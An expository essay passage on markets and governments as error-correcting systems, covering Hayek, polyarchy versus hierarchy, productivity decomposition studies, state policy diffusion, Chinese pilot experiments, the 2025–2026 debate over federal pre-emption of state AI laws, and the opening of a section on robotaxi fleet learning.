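If competition is a search, some competitors have to be wrong. Hayek thought that competition does good only by disappointing some people's expectations. A shopkeeper whose customers go elsewhere learns that her work has become less important to other people, perhaps for reasons unrelated to her skill or effort. She can respond without knowing those reasons. Hayek thought the main function of prices was to guide people's decisions about what to do, and only secondarily to make them work harder.

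Hayek also explained why good variants spread. When a few people try a new method and it works, everyone who sells in the same market has to imitate them or lose income. He called this "a kind of impersonal coercion" and thought it was one of the main reasons people dislike competition. The process depends on the few being free to try the method, because if the majority can forbid it, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

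Hayek also argued that nobody can test how well competition works in the cases where it is useful, because an observer who does not know what there was to discover cannot say how much of it the market found. The only test he allowed was a comparison between societies that use competition and societies that do not. This goes too far, because researchers can measure whether the firms that enter an industry are more productive than the ones that leave, even though they cannot count the discoveries a market missed. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, separates two tasks within Hayek's argument: using the knowledge already scattered through society and creating new knowledge through innovation. A market might be good at one and mediocre at the other.

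### Two judges and a pile of proposals

Hayek's argument leaves open how many people should have the power to approve an experiment. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) gave economists a simple way to think about this by comparing a decentralized system, a "polyarchy", with a centralized one, a "hierarchy". Everyone who judges proposals makes mistakes, and the way a system combines their judgements determines which of those mistakes affect its decisions.

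Suppose two judges work independently, and each accepts a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. In a polyarchy, a proposal goes ahead if either judge accepts it, as when an inventor refused by one bank can apply to another. A good proposal is stopped only if both judges reject it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 96% of good proposals go ahead. A bad proposal is stopped with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 51% of bad proposals also go ahead. In a hierarchy, both judges must accept, as when a department head and then a director have to sign. That lets through 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good proposals and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones.

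The table applies these figures to 100 proposals, half of them good. In the last two columns, each good project gains 2 units, while each bad one loses 1 unit in one column and 3 in the other.

| Who must approve | Good projects started | Bad projects started | Net gain if a bad project loses 1 | Net gain if a bad project loses 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two judges | 48 | 25.5 | 70.5 | 19.5 |
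| A single judge | 40 | 15 | 65 | 35 |
| Both judges | 32 | 4.5 | 59.5 | 50.5 |

Neither system is better in general. If a judge accepts a certain kind of proposal with probability *p*, the polyarchy's probability of accepting it exceeds the hierarchy's by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the two judges disagree. This difference is 0.32 for good proposals and 0.42 for bad ones. With equal numbers of each, the polyarchy is better when a good project gains more than 0.42 / 0.32, or about 1.3 times, what a bad one loses. If only one proposal in ten is good, a good project has to gain almost twelve times what a bad one loses.

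Letting many people decide independently whether to start a project makes sense when failures do little harm and missing a success would mean losing a large benefit. A restaurant that fails costs its owner her savings, but the next tenant can use the kitchen, and a restaurant that succeeds may spread to other towns. A dam that fails can drown people in the town below, so it makes sense to require several engineers to agree before anyone builds one. Losses also grow the longer a failing firm stays open, so a law that keeps such firms alive weakens the case for letting many people start projects.

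The polyarchy's advantage grows for ideas that most people think are foolish. If only one judge in ten would accept a good idea, a hierarchy of two accepts it 1% of the time, while at least one of twenty independent investors accepts it 88% of the time. But such a market also screens out very little. With ten judges of the original kind, at least one accepts a bad proposal 97% of the time, so the market relies on later failures to eliminate bad ideas.

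All these figures assume that the judges err independently. Two judges who always agree produce the same results as a single judge, whether one or both must approve. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the polyarchy accepts 88% of good proposals instead of 96%. Investors can also lose their independence by watching each other. When half of all proposals are good, only 22% of those that one judge has rejected are good, so a second investor who hears about the rejection has good reason to refuse without looking. If every investor reasons this way, the inventor has in effect faced only one judge.

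Sah and Stiglitz (1986) also found, in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are more centralized. One person at the top, whether unusually capable or poor, can affect the quality of appointments throughout the system. When many people make appointments separately, their good and bad choices partly cancel out in any one year.

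### Splitting productivity growth into its parts

If markets correct mistakes by replacing bad firms with better ones, this should raise an industry's productivity, the amount it produces from a given quantity of labour and other inputs. An industry can become more productive because its existing plants improve, because its better plants grow at the expense of the others, or because new plants replace worse ones. Economists separate these three effects by weighting each plant by its share of the industry's output or employment.

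Here is a made-up industry with an average productivity of 100 at the start. Plant C closes and plant D opens.

| Plant | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 100 | 40% | 100 |
| B | 30% | 120 | 40% | 130 |
| C | 20% | 70 | closed | closed |
| D | not yet open | not yet open | 20% | 110 |

The new average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 130 + 0.2 × 110 = 114, a gain of 14. Plant B's improvement, at its old share of the industry, contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3, the "within" part. B was already 20 points better than average and gained a tenth of the industry, which contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2, the "between" part. B also improved while it was growing, which contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1, the "cross" part. The new plant D is 10 points better than the old average and has a fifth of the industry, so its entry contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2. Plant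 C was 30 points worse than average and had a fifth of the industry, so its exit contributes 0.2 × 30 = 6. Entry and exit together contribute 8 of the 14 points, mostly through C's exit.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this method to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. New and growing plants created jobs equal to about 39% of manufacturing employment, while closing and shrinking plants destroyed jobs equal to about 46%. New plants accounted for 58% of the jobs created, and closures for 62% of those destroyed. Some of this movement was required by the sector's overall decline. About three-quarters of the rest took place among plants in the same narrow industry, as one would expect if rivals were trying different ways of making similar things.

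Multifactor productivity, which measures output against all inputs combined, rose by 10.24% over the decade in the average industry. The table breaks down this growth by source, using two versions of the method. The first weights each plant's improvement by its share in 1977, as in the example above, and the second uses the average of its shares in 1977 and 1987.

| Source of growth | Using 1977 shares | Using average shares |
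| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement within continuing plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts between continuing plants | −8% | 10% |
| Plants that improved while growing (cross) | 34% | Not separate |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

The estimates for continuing plants depend heavily on the method, partly because of measurement error. If a plant reports too little output in 1977 and the right amount in 1987, its output and productivity both seem to have grown faster than they did, which inflates the cross part and shrinks the within part. The contribution of entry and exit barely changes between the two methods, and is about 30% when productivity is measured as output per hour of work instead.

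The share of productivity growth that comes from entry and exit changes with the business cycle. It was larger in 1977–82 and 1987–92 than in the strong years between, because the productivity gap between entering and exiting plants was large compared with the industry's productivity growth, which was low. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan rule out the explanation that recessions close more plants, since entering and exiting plants did not make up an especially large part of the industry in those years.

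Turnover changed retailing even more than manufacturing. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, a 2006 study of the 1990s, the same three economists found that virtually all growth in retail labour productivity came from more productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. The productivity gap between independent shops that closed and new branches of national chains accounted for a disproportionate share of that growth. This kind of selection can leave fewer alternatives for later selection. When a chain with one way of running a shop replaces fifty independent owners, average productivity may rise, but one company now makes the decisions that fifty owners used to make, and the number of different methods may fall too.

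The importance of entry and exit also differs between countries and periods. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2015) found that in Chile and Korea the entry and exit of plants accounted for more of manufacturing productivity growth when the whole economy was growing fast. Kehoe and Ruhl, who co-wrote the paper, contrast the American share of 25% with the 72% that other researchers found for China using the same method. These results fit Hayek's expectation that competition leads to the most discoveries where it was previously restricted. He added that a high growth rate is often a sign of bad past policies.

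### How much existing firms contribute

The most serious challenge to the importance of new firms comes from Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) in *How Destructive is Innovation?* They wanted to know how much growth comes from *creative destruction*, in which one firm takes over another's market with a better product, and how much comes from firms that improve their own products or introduce entirely new ones. They used records of all private American firms outside farming and a few other sectors from 1983 to 2013, and counted a firm as an entrant for its first five years.

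Nobody directly records how much of the whole economy's growth comes from creative destruction, so economists have inferred it from changes in employment. A firm that takes a product from a rival should grow suddenly, and the rival should shrink suddenly. A firm that improves its own product should grow a little. If creative destruction were the only source of growth, most changes in employment would be large, but many are small.

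In the simplest model of creative destruction, a firm closes only when rivals take all of its products. If a one-product firm closes with probability *q*, a firm with *n* products closes with probability *q* to the power of *n*. Large firms in the data were about 16 times the size of small ones, so under this model they should almost never have closed. But about 6% of them closed each year, compared with about 8% of small firms. Large firms must often be large because they have a few very good products, and they can close if they lose those few.

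| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual productivity growth | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |
| Share from firms less than five years old | 32.5% | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| Share from older firms taking over rivals' products | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Share from older firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

By these estimates, existing firms supplied between two-thirds and four-fifths of growth, mostly by improving what they already sold. That weakens any claim that economies improve mainly by letting bad firms die. When a firm improves its own product, someone there has often diagnosed a fault and worked out how to fix it.

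But the table also shows why entry still matters. Young firms' contribution to growth, which is the product of the first two rows, fell from 0.54 percentage points a year in the first decade to 0.27 in the last. Total growth fell by 0.34 points over the same period, so that decline accounts for more than three-quarters of the slowdown. Older firms contributed nearly as much in the last decade as in the first.

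The model behind these estimates does not fit the data perfectly. In the last decade, firms that grew to less than three times their size accounted for 36% of job creation, compared with only 21% in the model. The larger share of such small changes would suggest an even bigger role for existing firms' own improvements. A check on manufacturing suggests the opposite. Estimating how much each firm would have grown based on its productivity alone lowers small changes' share of job creation from 50% to 32%, which suggests more creative destruction than employment figures show.

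The disagreement with the retail study is partly about what counts as new. A supermarket chain's new branch is an entrant in a count of shops, but Garcia-Macia and colleagues treat it as part of an existing firm. New workplaces account for much of the job creation in their own data. When they exclude workplaces that opened or closed, the five-year job creation rate falls from 32.5% to 10.1%. Both studies can be right, because replacing worse workplaces with better ones is very important and established firms own many of the better ones.

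Neither method shows what would happen if new firms could not enter, because both record who made an improvement but not what pushed them to make it. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, the American steel industry shifted from large integrated mills towards smaller "mini-mills", and many old plants stayed open, retooled and shed workers. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attribute 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour from 1977 to 1987 to improvement within continuing plants. Yet entry and exit also played a major part in the restructuring, and an old mill that modernizes because a new competitor is underselling it still counts as a continuing plant that improved. Hayek's forced imitation is therefore counted in the within part, and the 26% for entry and exit in manufacturing probably underestimates what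 manufacturing would have lost without them.

The benefit of new firms can also be hard to see because it comes late. *Chaos Before Order* (Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, 2022) builds on the hypothesis that a period of innovation begins with a surge of new firms. Their experiments then widen the differences in productivity within an industry, and average productivity growth may even fall. Growth speeds up only after a shakeout, when the worse firms have gone. Before the shakeout, an observer would see many struggling firms and little improvement. A government that then rescued the weakest firms, or picked one standard method for all of them, would get little of the benefit, even though the industry had already been through the disruption of trying many methods.

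### Markets select for profit

Customers and lenders respond to prices and profits. They do not observe how efficiently a firm uses its inputs, and a firm can be profitable for other reasons. Suppose two concrete plants each spend 1,000 on inputs. The first makes 110 tonnes and sells them at 9 a tonne because it has competitors nearby, so it takes in 990 and loses 10. The second makes 90 tonnes but charges 12 a tonne because it is the only plant in its town, so it takes in 1,080 and makes a profit of 80. If nothing changes, the first plant will close even though it is more efficient.

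Most productivity statistics measure output by its sales value, so they can rank a plant that charges high prices above one that makes more from the same inputs. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher sales value per unit of input tended to charge higher ones. Earlier studies had therefore mixed together the effects of efficiency and demand on producers' survival, and had underestimated both.

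The result partly supports the case for selection, because efficiency helps firms survive more than economists had thought. It also raises the estimated value of entry. Young producers charged lower prices than established ones, so sales-based figures, including those for manufacturing above, make new plants look less efficient than they are. But strong demand also helps firms survive, and a firm may have it because its product is better or only because its customers have no alternative. Selection will remove a mistake only if the mistake costs the firm money. A monopolist can keep an inefficient method for decades, and other firms may copy the method because they see the monopolist's profits.

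### Why fewer new firms appeared

The share of American firms less than a year old fell from about 13% in 1980 to about 8% later. Garcia-Macia and colleagues report that the share of workers at firms less than five years old also fell between 1983–1993 and 2003–2013, by 8 percentage points to about 15%. They say this decline explains about two-thirds of the fall in job creation.

Some of this decline may be harmless. Employment grew by 2.4% a year in the first of those decades and by 0.5% in the last, while the average size of a firm hardly changed, so the economy needed fewer additional firms. If 8% of firms close each year, the entry rate must be 10.4% for the number of firms to grow by 2.4%, but only 8.5% for it to grow by 0.5%. That difference of about two points is less than half of the fall from 13% to 8%. The indirect effect may be larger, because young firms fail more often than old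 ones, so an economy with fewer of them has fewer failures to replace.

Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda, in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), asked why jobs had been moving between firms less than before. They found that differences in productivity between firms had grown, but firms' hiring had become less responsive to them. In evolutionary terms, variation had increased while selection had weakened. A highly productive firm still grew faster than an unproductive one, but by a smaller margin than in earlier decades. The decline therefore could not be explained by firms becoming more alike, which would have given workers less reason to move.

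In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates modeled competition between leading firms and followers who can learn from them. They asked which change would best reproduce several trends at once, including lower entry of new firms and rising concentration. In the model, the most important change was a slower spread of knowledge from leaders to followers. If that is right, the main problem is that good methods still appear but stay inside the firms that found them, and people who might have started a competing firm can see that they would not catch up.

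These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If slower workforce growth is the cause, a lower entry rate does not mean the market has become worse at correcting mistakes. If hiring has become less responsive to productivity, subsidies for new firms would add variants to a market that is already slow to sort them. If followers can no longer copy leaders, it may help more to make knowledge easier to obtain, for instance by limiting how long patents or employment contracts can keep it in one firm.

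By contrast, applications to start a business have risen sharply. The US Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million in 2019, about 5.4 million in 2021, and more than 5 million every year through 2024. But an application is only a request for a tax number, and most applicants never hire anyone. The Bureau classes only about a third of applications as likely to lead to a business with employees. The increase shows that more people are considering starting a business, but a new variant reaches the market only when an applicant begins to sell something.

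AI could increase or reduce the entry of new firms. Founders who use AI to write code and draft contracts need less money to test an idea and lose less if it fails. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, smaller losses from bad projects make it more worthwhile to let many people try. But established firms can use AI to improve their existing products, and Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that such improvements were already the largest source of growth. The number of new firms will also be a worse measure of variety if many of them rent the same AI model, because those firms could all fail at once for the same reason.

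## Policy experiments in American states and Chinese provinces

A firm with a bad method eventually runs out of money, but a government can keep a bad policy for decades. States do not close when their schools fail, and few families move across a border because of a single law. Selection among policies therefore depends mostly on people noticing that something works in one place and adopting it in another. The United States and China both try many policies in parallel. Each American state decides for itself what to try and what to copy, while China's central government authorises local trials and decides which of them the rest of the country will follow.

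### States as laboratories

The usual American argument for letting states experiment with policy comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and Liebmann set up an ice business in Oklahoma City without one. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued to stop him, but the Court sided with Liebmann. In a passage of the dissent quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". Other states could watch the experiment without sharing the risk.

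*States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (Conversable Economist, 2015) notes the irony that such a famous defence of state experiments comes from the losing side of the case. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official syllabus, the majority held that a state cannot save a law that infringes constitutional liberty by calling it an experiment. Liebmann was also trying something, and letting Oklahoma test its licensing law would mean stopping him from testing an ice plant. Giving states more choice can therefore leave the people and firms inside them with less.

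Brandeis's idea has lasted anyway. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) reports that it has been used in the Supreme Court to defend state choices on medical marijuana, physician-assisted suicide and jury procedure. The idea is that a failed law harms only the state that passed it, which is true as long as the law's effects stay inside that state. It is also that other states learn from the result, which requires them to look at it and act on it.

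Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described a more general version in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). *Polycentric governance* is government by many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of one another, often at several overlapping levels. They treated whether the centres actually act independently as an empirical question. Reformers at the time thought the dozens of towns and districts around an American city were disorderly and wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom tested that belief by comparing neighbourhoods policed by small local forces with similar neighbourhoods policed by a large city force. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, she recalled that the researchers had found no case in which the large force did better. That result supports having many governments, but it does not show that they learn from one another.

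### Why states may wait for each other

In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), Susan Rose-Ackerman questioned whether a federal system would produce many experiments. A state that tries a new policy pays for the whole trial, while every other state can use the result for free, which economists call *free riding*.

In a hypothetical example, ten states could each try a new job-training scheme. A trial costs 10 million dollars and has a one in four chance of working, and a scheme that works is worth 60 million to each state that uses it. On average, a state that runs the trial gains 15 million, or 5 million after costs. A state that waits while another runs the trial gains the same 15 million without paying for it.

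If all ten states must decide at once, each will be willing to run the trial only if it thinks the others probably won't. If each state runs the trial with probability *t*, a state that waits gains 15 × (1 − (1 − *t*)⁹) million on average. When *t* is about 4.4%, this equals the 5 million a state would gain by running the trial itself, so no state has a reason to change its behaviour. The chance that nobody runs the trial is then 64%. It would be 44% with two states and 66% with fifty, so a trial becomes less likely as the number of states grows, even though it would be worth more to the country. A national government that counted the gains of all ten states would compare 150 million with the cost of 10 million and go ahead.

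Rose-Ackerman also argued that a governor who is well ahead in the polls has little to gain from a risky policy and could lose office if it fails, while one who expects to lose has good reason to gamble. Politicians may therefore try new policies more because they are in political trouble than because the ideas are promising. Cai and Treisman modelled elections in centralized and decentralized democracies and concluded that central governments would usually experiment more.

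These models exaggerate the problem because they leave out many of the reasons states have to act. States differ in how badly they need a solution, and the one with the worst problem may not be able to wait. Copying also takes work, and some politicians want the credit for being first. American states have introduced hundreds of new policies since 1950. But the number of laws does not show that states experiment enough, because nobody can count the trials that never happened.

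### Trials that are too different to copy

States can also respond to free riding by testing policies that their neighbours won't want to copy. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, showed how this could happen in a model where states choose both whether to experiment and which policy to test.

In a small example of the mechanism, two states want to offer free child care. Voters in state A want 20 hours a week, and voters in state B want 22. A trial costs 30 and has an even chance of producing a scheme that works. A working scheme is worth 100 to a state if it offers the hours its voters want, and 5 less for each hour above or below that. After the trials, each state adopts the working scheme that suits it best. State A has decided to run a trial and only has to choose the number of hours.

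| Trials | A's average gain | B's average gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tests 20 hours, B waits and copies | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| A tests 17 hours, B tests 22 | 36.25 | 38.75 | 75 |
| A tests 20 hours, B tests 22 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 |

The third arrangement is best for the two states together, but it would not last, because B can get 45 by cancelling its trial and waiting for A's. If A tests only 17 hours, the scheme suits B so badly that B runs its own trial. A can then adopt B's scheme if its own fails, and prefers B's even when both succeed. A therefore nearly doubles its gain by testing a scheme that neither state's voters want.

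More variety in the plants' cytoplasm would have made the corn crop safer from blight, but when states have to learn from each other's results, their trials can be too different. In a 2012 presentation, Callander and Harstad mention California testing environmental standards and Alabama testing school vouchers. Those trials would not help a state that wants neither policy.

Their remedy is to let states experiment first and then have the central government impose a common policy. Each state wants its scheme to be adopted nationally, so it has a reason to run a trial and to choose something other states could accept. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this needs only a "clumsy central government", one that can't dictate much but can nudge states in the same direction. However, a common policy leaves the country without a reserve of alternatives like the one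 that ended the corn blight, and the central government must recognise which scheme worked.

### Whether successful policies spread

Some of the best evidence that states copy success comes from children's health insurance. In 1997 Congress created a programme for children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people, but could not afford private insurance. The federal government paid most of the cost, and each state designed its own scheme. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Craig Volden compared every pair of states between 1998 and 2001 to see when one state's scheme became more like the other's. States were more likely to move towards the schemes of states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. They also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets.

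Frederick Boehmke objected in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) that this method can mistake a general trend for copying. If every state is making its scheme more generous for its own reasons, each change brings it closer to the states that were already generous, even if its officials never looked at them. A general trend would not so easily explain why states moved towards the successful schemes in particular, so Volden's result is still some evidence of copying. But the programme was an unusually easy case, because all the states had the same goal and an obvious measure of success, and federal money made failure cheaper for them.

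A much wider study, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), suggests that whether states copy each other's policies now depends heavily on party. It covers 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt an existing policy was whether nearby states had adopted it, and similarity in voters' preferences also mattered. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether the party that controls the state also controls the states that already have the policy. States have also been adopting policies faster. DellaVigna and Kim conclude that states learning from one another, or having similar needs, could explain the earlier pattern but not the recent one.

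DellaVigna and Kim write in ProMarket that the recent pattern appears on both sides of politics and across policy areas, though they add that polarization is not the only possible cause. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives examples of such partisan copying, including cannabis legalization and gun regulation among Democratic states, and voter identification laws and abortion bans among Republican ones.

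If 25 states always followed one party's model and 25 followed the other's, the fifty states would try only two policies on each issue. It would also be harder to tell which policy worked. When only Democratic states adopt a law, a researcher who compares them with Republican states cannot easily separate the law's effect from the effects of income, religion, city size and all the other laws that differ between the two groups. Researchers would learn more from a few states that broke with their party than from another ten that followed it.

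Even within one government, good evidence does not guarantee that a policy will be adopted. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 American cities, most of which tested small changes to how a city communicated with residents. The cities later used the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the result did little to predict which ones. Whether the trial had altered a letter or message the city was already sending mattered much more. These officials had run the trials themselves, so they did not have to trust evidence from a rival state. Much of the difficulty was that nobody had the job of putting the result into practice.

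### Trials that the centre authorises

China has a stronger mechanism for spreading results. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described it in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) as "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try a new policy in a few places, often with the protection of a senior leader. If higher officials like the results, they present those places as models and extend the trial to more sites. The central government then revises the policy and turns it into national rules. Chinese officials call this moving "from point to surface". Heilmann traced the method to land reform in areas the Communist Party controlled before 1949.

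In 1978 farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's land among households. Provincial leaders tolerated the practice, and harvests rose. The central leadership endorsed household farming in stages over the next few years, and by 1984 it had replaced collective farming in almost all of rural China. The central government had not designed the policy and at first did not permit it, but with its endorsement the reform spread nationwide faster than any American state could have spread one.

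China's policy trials belong in the two-by-two table of deciders and choices under one decider with several variants. Local governments have no constitutional right to continue a trial that the centre wants to stop. Heilmann thought the centre's role was essential because leaders could protect a controversial policy from its opponents while it was still small. Chinese trials also avoid much of the free-riding problem, since an official who runs a successful one may win promotion.

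According to Heilmann, the method worked well where local elites could profit from reform, as they could from new private and foreign businesses. It largely failed to improve social services, where the people who would have benefited had little influence over officials' careers. Officials mostly put forward variants that somebody with power wanted.

### Favourable sites and extra effort

The career rewards that encourage Chinese officials to run trials also give them a reason to make the trials look good. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied how much this distorts what the central government learns. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary of the same title.

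An earlier version of Wang and Yang's study, circulated in 2021, found that more than 80% of the experiments took place in localities more economically developed than a representative sample. During the trials, local politicians also made extra efforts that other places could not repeat when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the results.

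Unrepresentative test sites and extra effort by local officials can make a harmful policy look beneficial. A hypothetical policy raises incomes by 6% in rich counties and does nothing in poor ones, before costs of 3% of income everywhere. If 30% of people live in rich counties, and all incomes are treated as equal for simplicity, the average gain is 1.8%, so adopting the policy nationwide causes a net loss of 1.2%. But suppose the government first tests it in ten counties, nine of them rich, and extra effort by local officials adds 2 percentage points to the gain in each. The average measured gain is then 7.4%, or 4.4% after costs.

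A careful official might notice that most of the sites were rich and reweight the results to match the whole country. This lowers the measured gain to 3.8%, which still exceeds the cost. The official would reject the policy only after also correcting for the extra effort. More trials of the same kind would not help, because they would all contain the same two errors.

A central government can have good reasons to try a policy first in a favourable place. The first trial may only need to show that the policy can work at all, and a capable local government is less likely to spoil a good policy through bad administration. The problem arises when the central government treats the result as a forecast for the whole country. Wang and Yang's evidence suggests that this happens, but it does not show that China would have done better without trials, since even a biased trial can eliminate a policy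 that fails under the best conditions.

Misjudging a Chinese trial can therefore lead to a bad policy nationwide, while an American state's policies, good or bad, usually don't spread to other states. American governments can run good trials. In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in its Medicaid programme, and about 90,000 people signed up. The state drew names by lottery, which let researchers compare winners with otherwise similar losers. The winners used more health care and had less depression and fewer unpaid medical bills, but the researchers found no significant improvement in blood pressure or cholesterol after about two years. Supporters and opponents of Medicaid both cited the findings, and other states later decided whether to expand the programme mostly along party lines. Nobody had the authority or incentive to spread the lesson of Oregon's unbiased trial. Chinese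 ministries could apply what they learned from a trial nationwide, but the trial was often unrepresentative.

### State AI laws and federal pre-emption

American states are trying different ways of regulating AI, and Congress is debating whether to stop them through *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

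Some of the laws share requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) compares three that apply to the most advanced AI models. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York has similar disclosure and reporting rules and is adding an oversight office. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI, both regulated by these laws, helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism" because matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts.

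CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals won little support, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry was already doing became law. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, and no court had yet ruled. The original had been due to take effect at the end of June, so political pressure determined which law survived before there were any results to compare.

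Congress has so far passed no law pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In December he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). States kept legislating in the meantime (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, June 2026).

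Congress has moved away from broadly overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have pre-empted them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let states keep stronger protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft, and that none would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

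The industry's main argument is that complying with many different rules is costly. At a debate on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. If so, differences among state laws could reduce the variety of firms. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence.

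Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, made Brandeis's argument at the same debate. He said that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, and that a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which resembles Callander and Harstad's remedy of letting states go first.

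The laboratory argument is stronger for some laws than for others. A rule about chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants mostly affects people in the state that passes it, so researchers can compare that state with its neighbours. But a developer of advanced models usually sells the same model across the country. If Illinois makes it fix a dangerous fault, users in Texas are safer too, and if an audit delays a release, they also wait. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that fears of a patchwork are overblown because state laws increasingly set national standards in practice. That reasonably answers the industry's complaint, but laws that set national standards are less useful as experiments because no unaffected state remains for comparison. Fiefia would divide the work along similar lines, leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the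 states and giving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

A federal minimum that states may exceed, which Trahan's outline calls "floor preemption", would let states test stronger protections, but not whether weaker ones do as well at lower cost. A federal maximum would let them test only weaker protections, and if it were also the minimum, they could test neither. A maximum that Congress passed in 2027 could block the Illinois audits before the first one. Even if the audits go ahead, they may be less useful as a test. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If they all comply, there will be no unaudited developers left for comparison when the Illinois requirement begins.

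## How a robotaxi fleet corrects one shared driver

When an American state passes a bad law, researchers can compare that state with the other forty-nine. A robotaxi company has much less to compare, because most of its cars run the same software and share its faults. The company has to notice a fault, find the cause and change the whole fleet, because it can't wait for the worse cars to fail and then copy the better ones.

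Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading American robotaxi operator. It must report safety defects to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders can follow several of its faults from the first known event to the repair and see which repairs lasted.

### What a fleet can learn that a driver cannot

Each car records what its sensors detected and what its software did in response. The company gathers these records, and engineers search them for events that look wrong. They work out why the software acted as it did, write a change, test it, and send the new version to every car. This is called *fleet learning*, although a car doesn't correct its own software after a mistake. Until the company sends an update, every car will repeat the mistake in the same situation.

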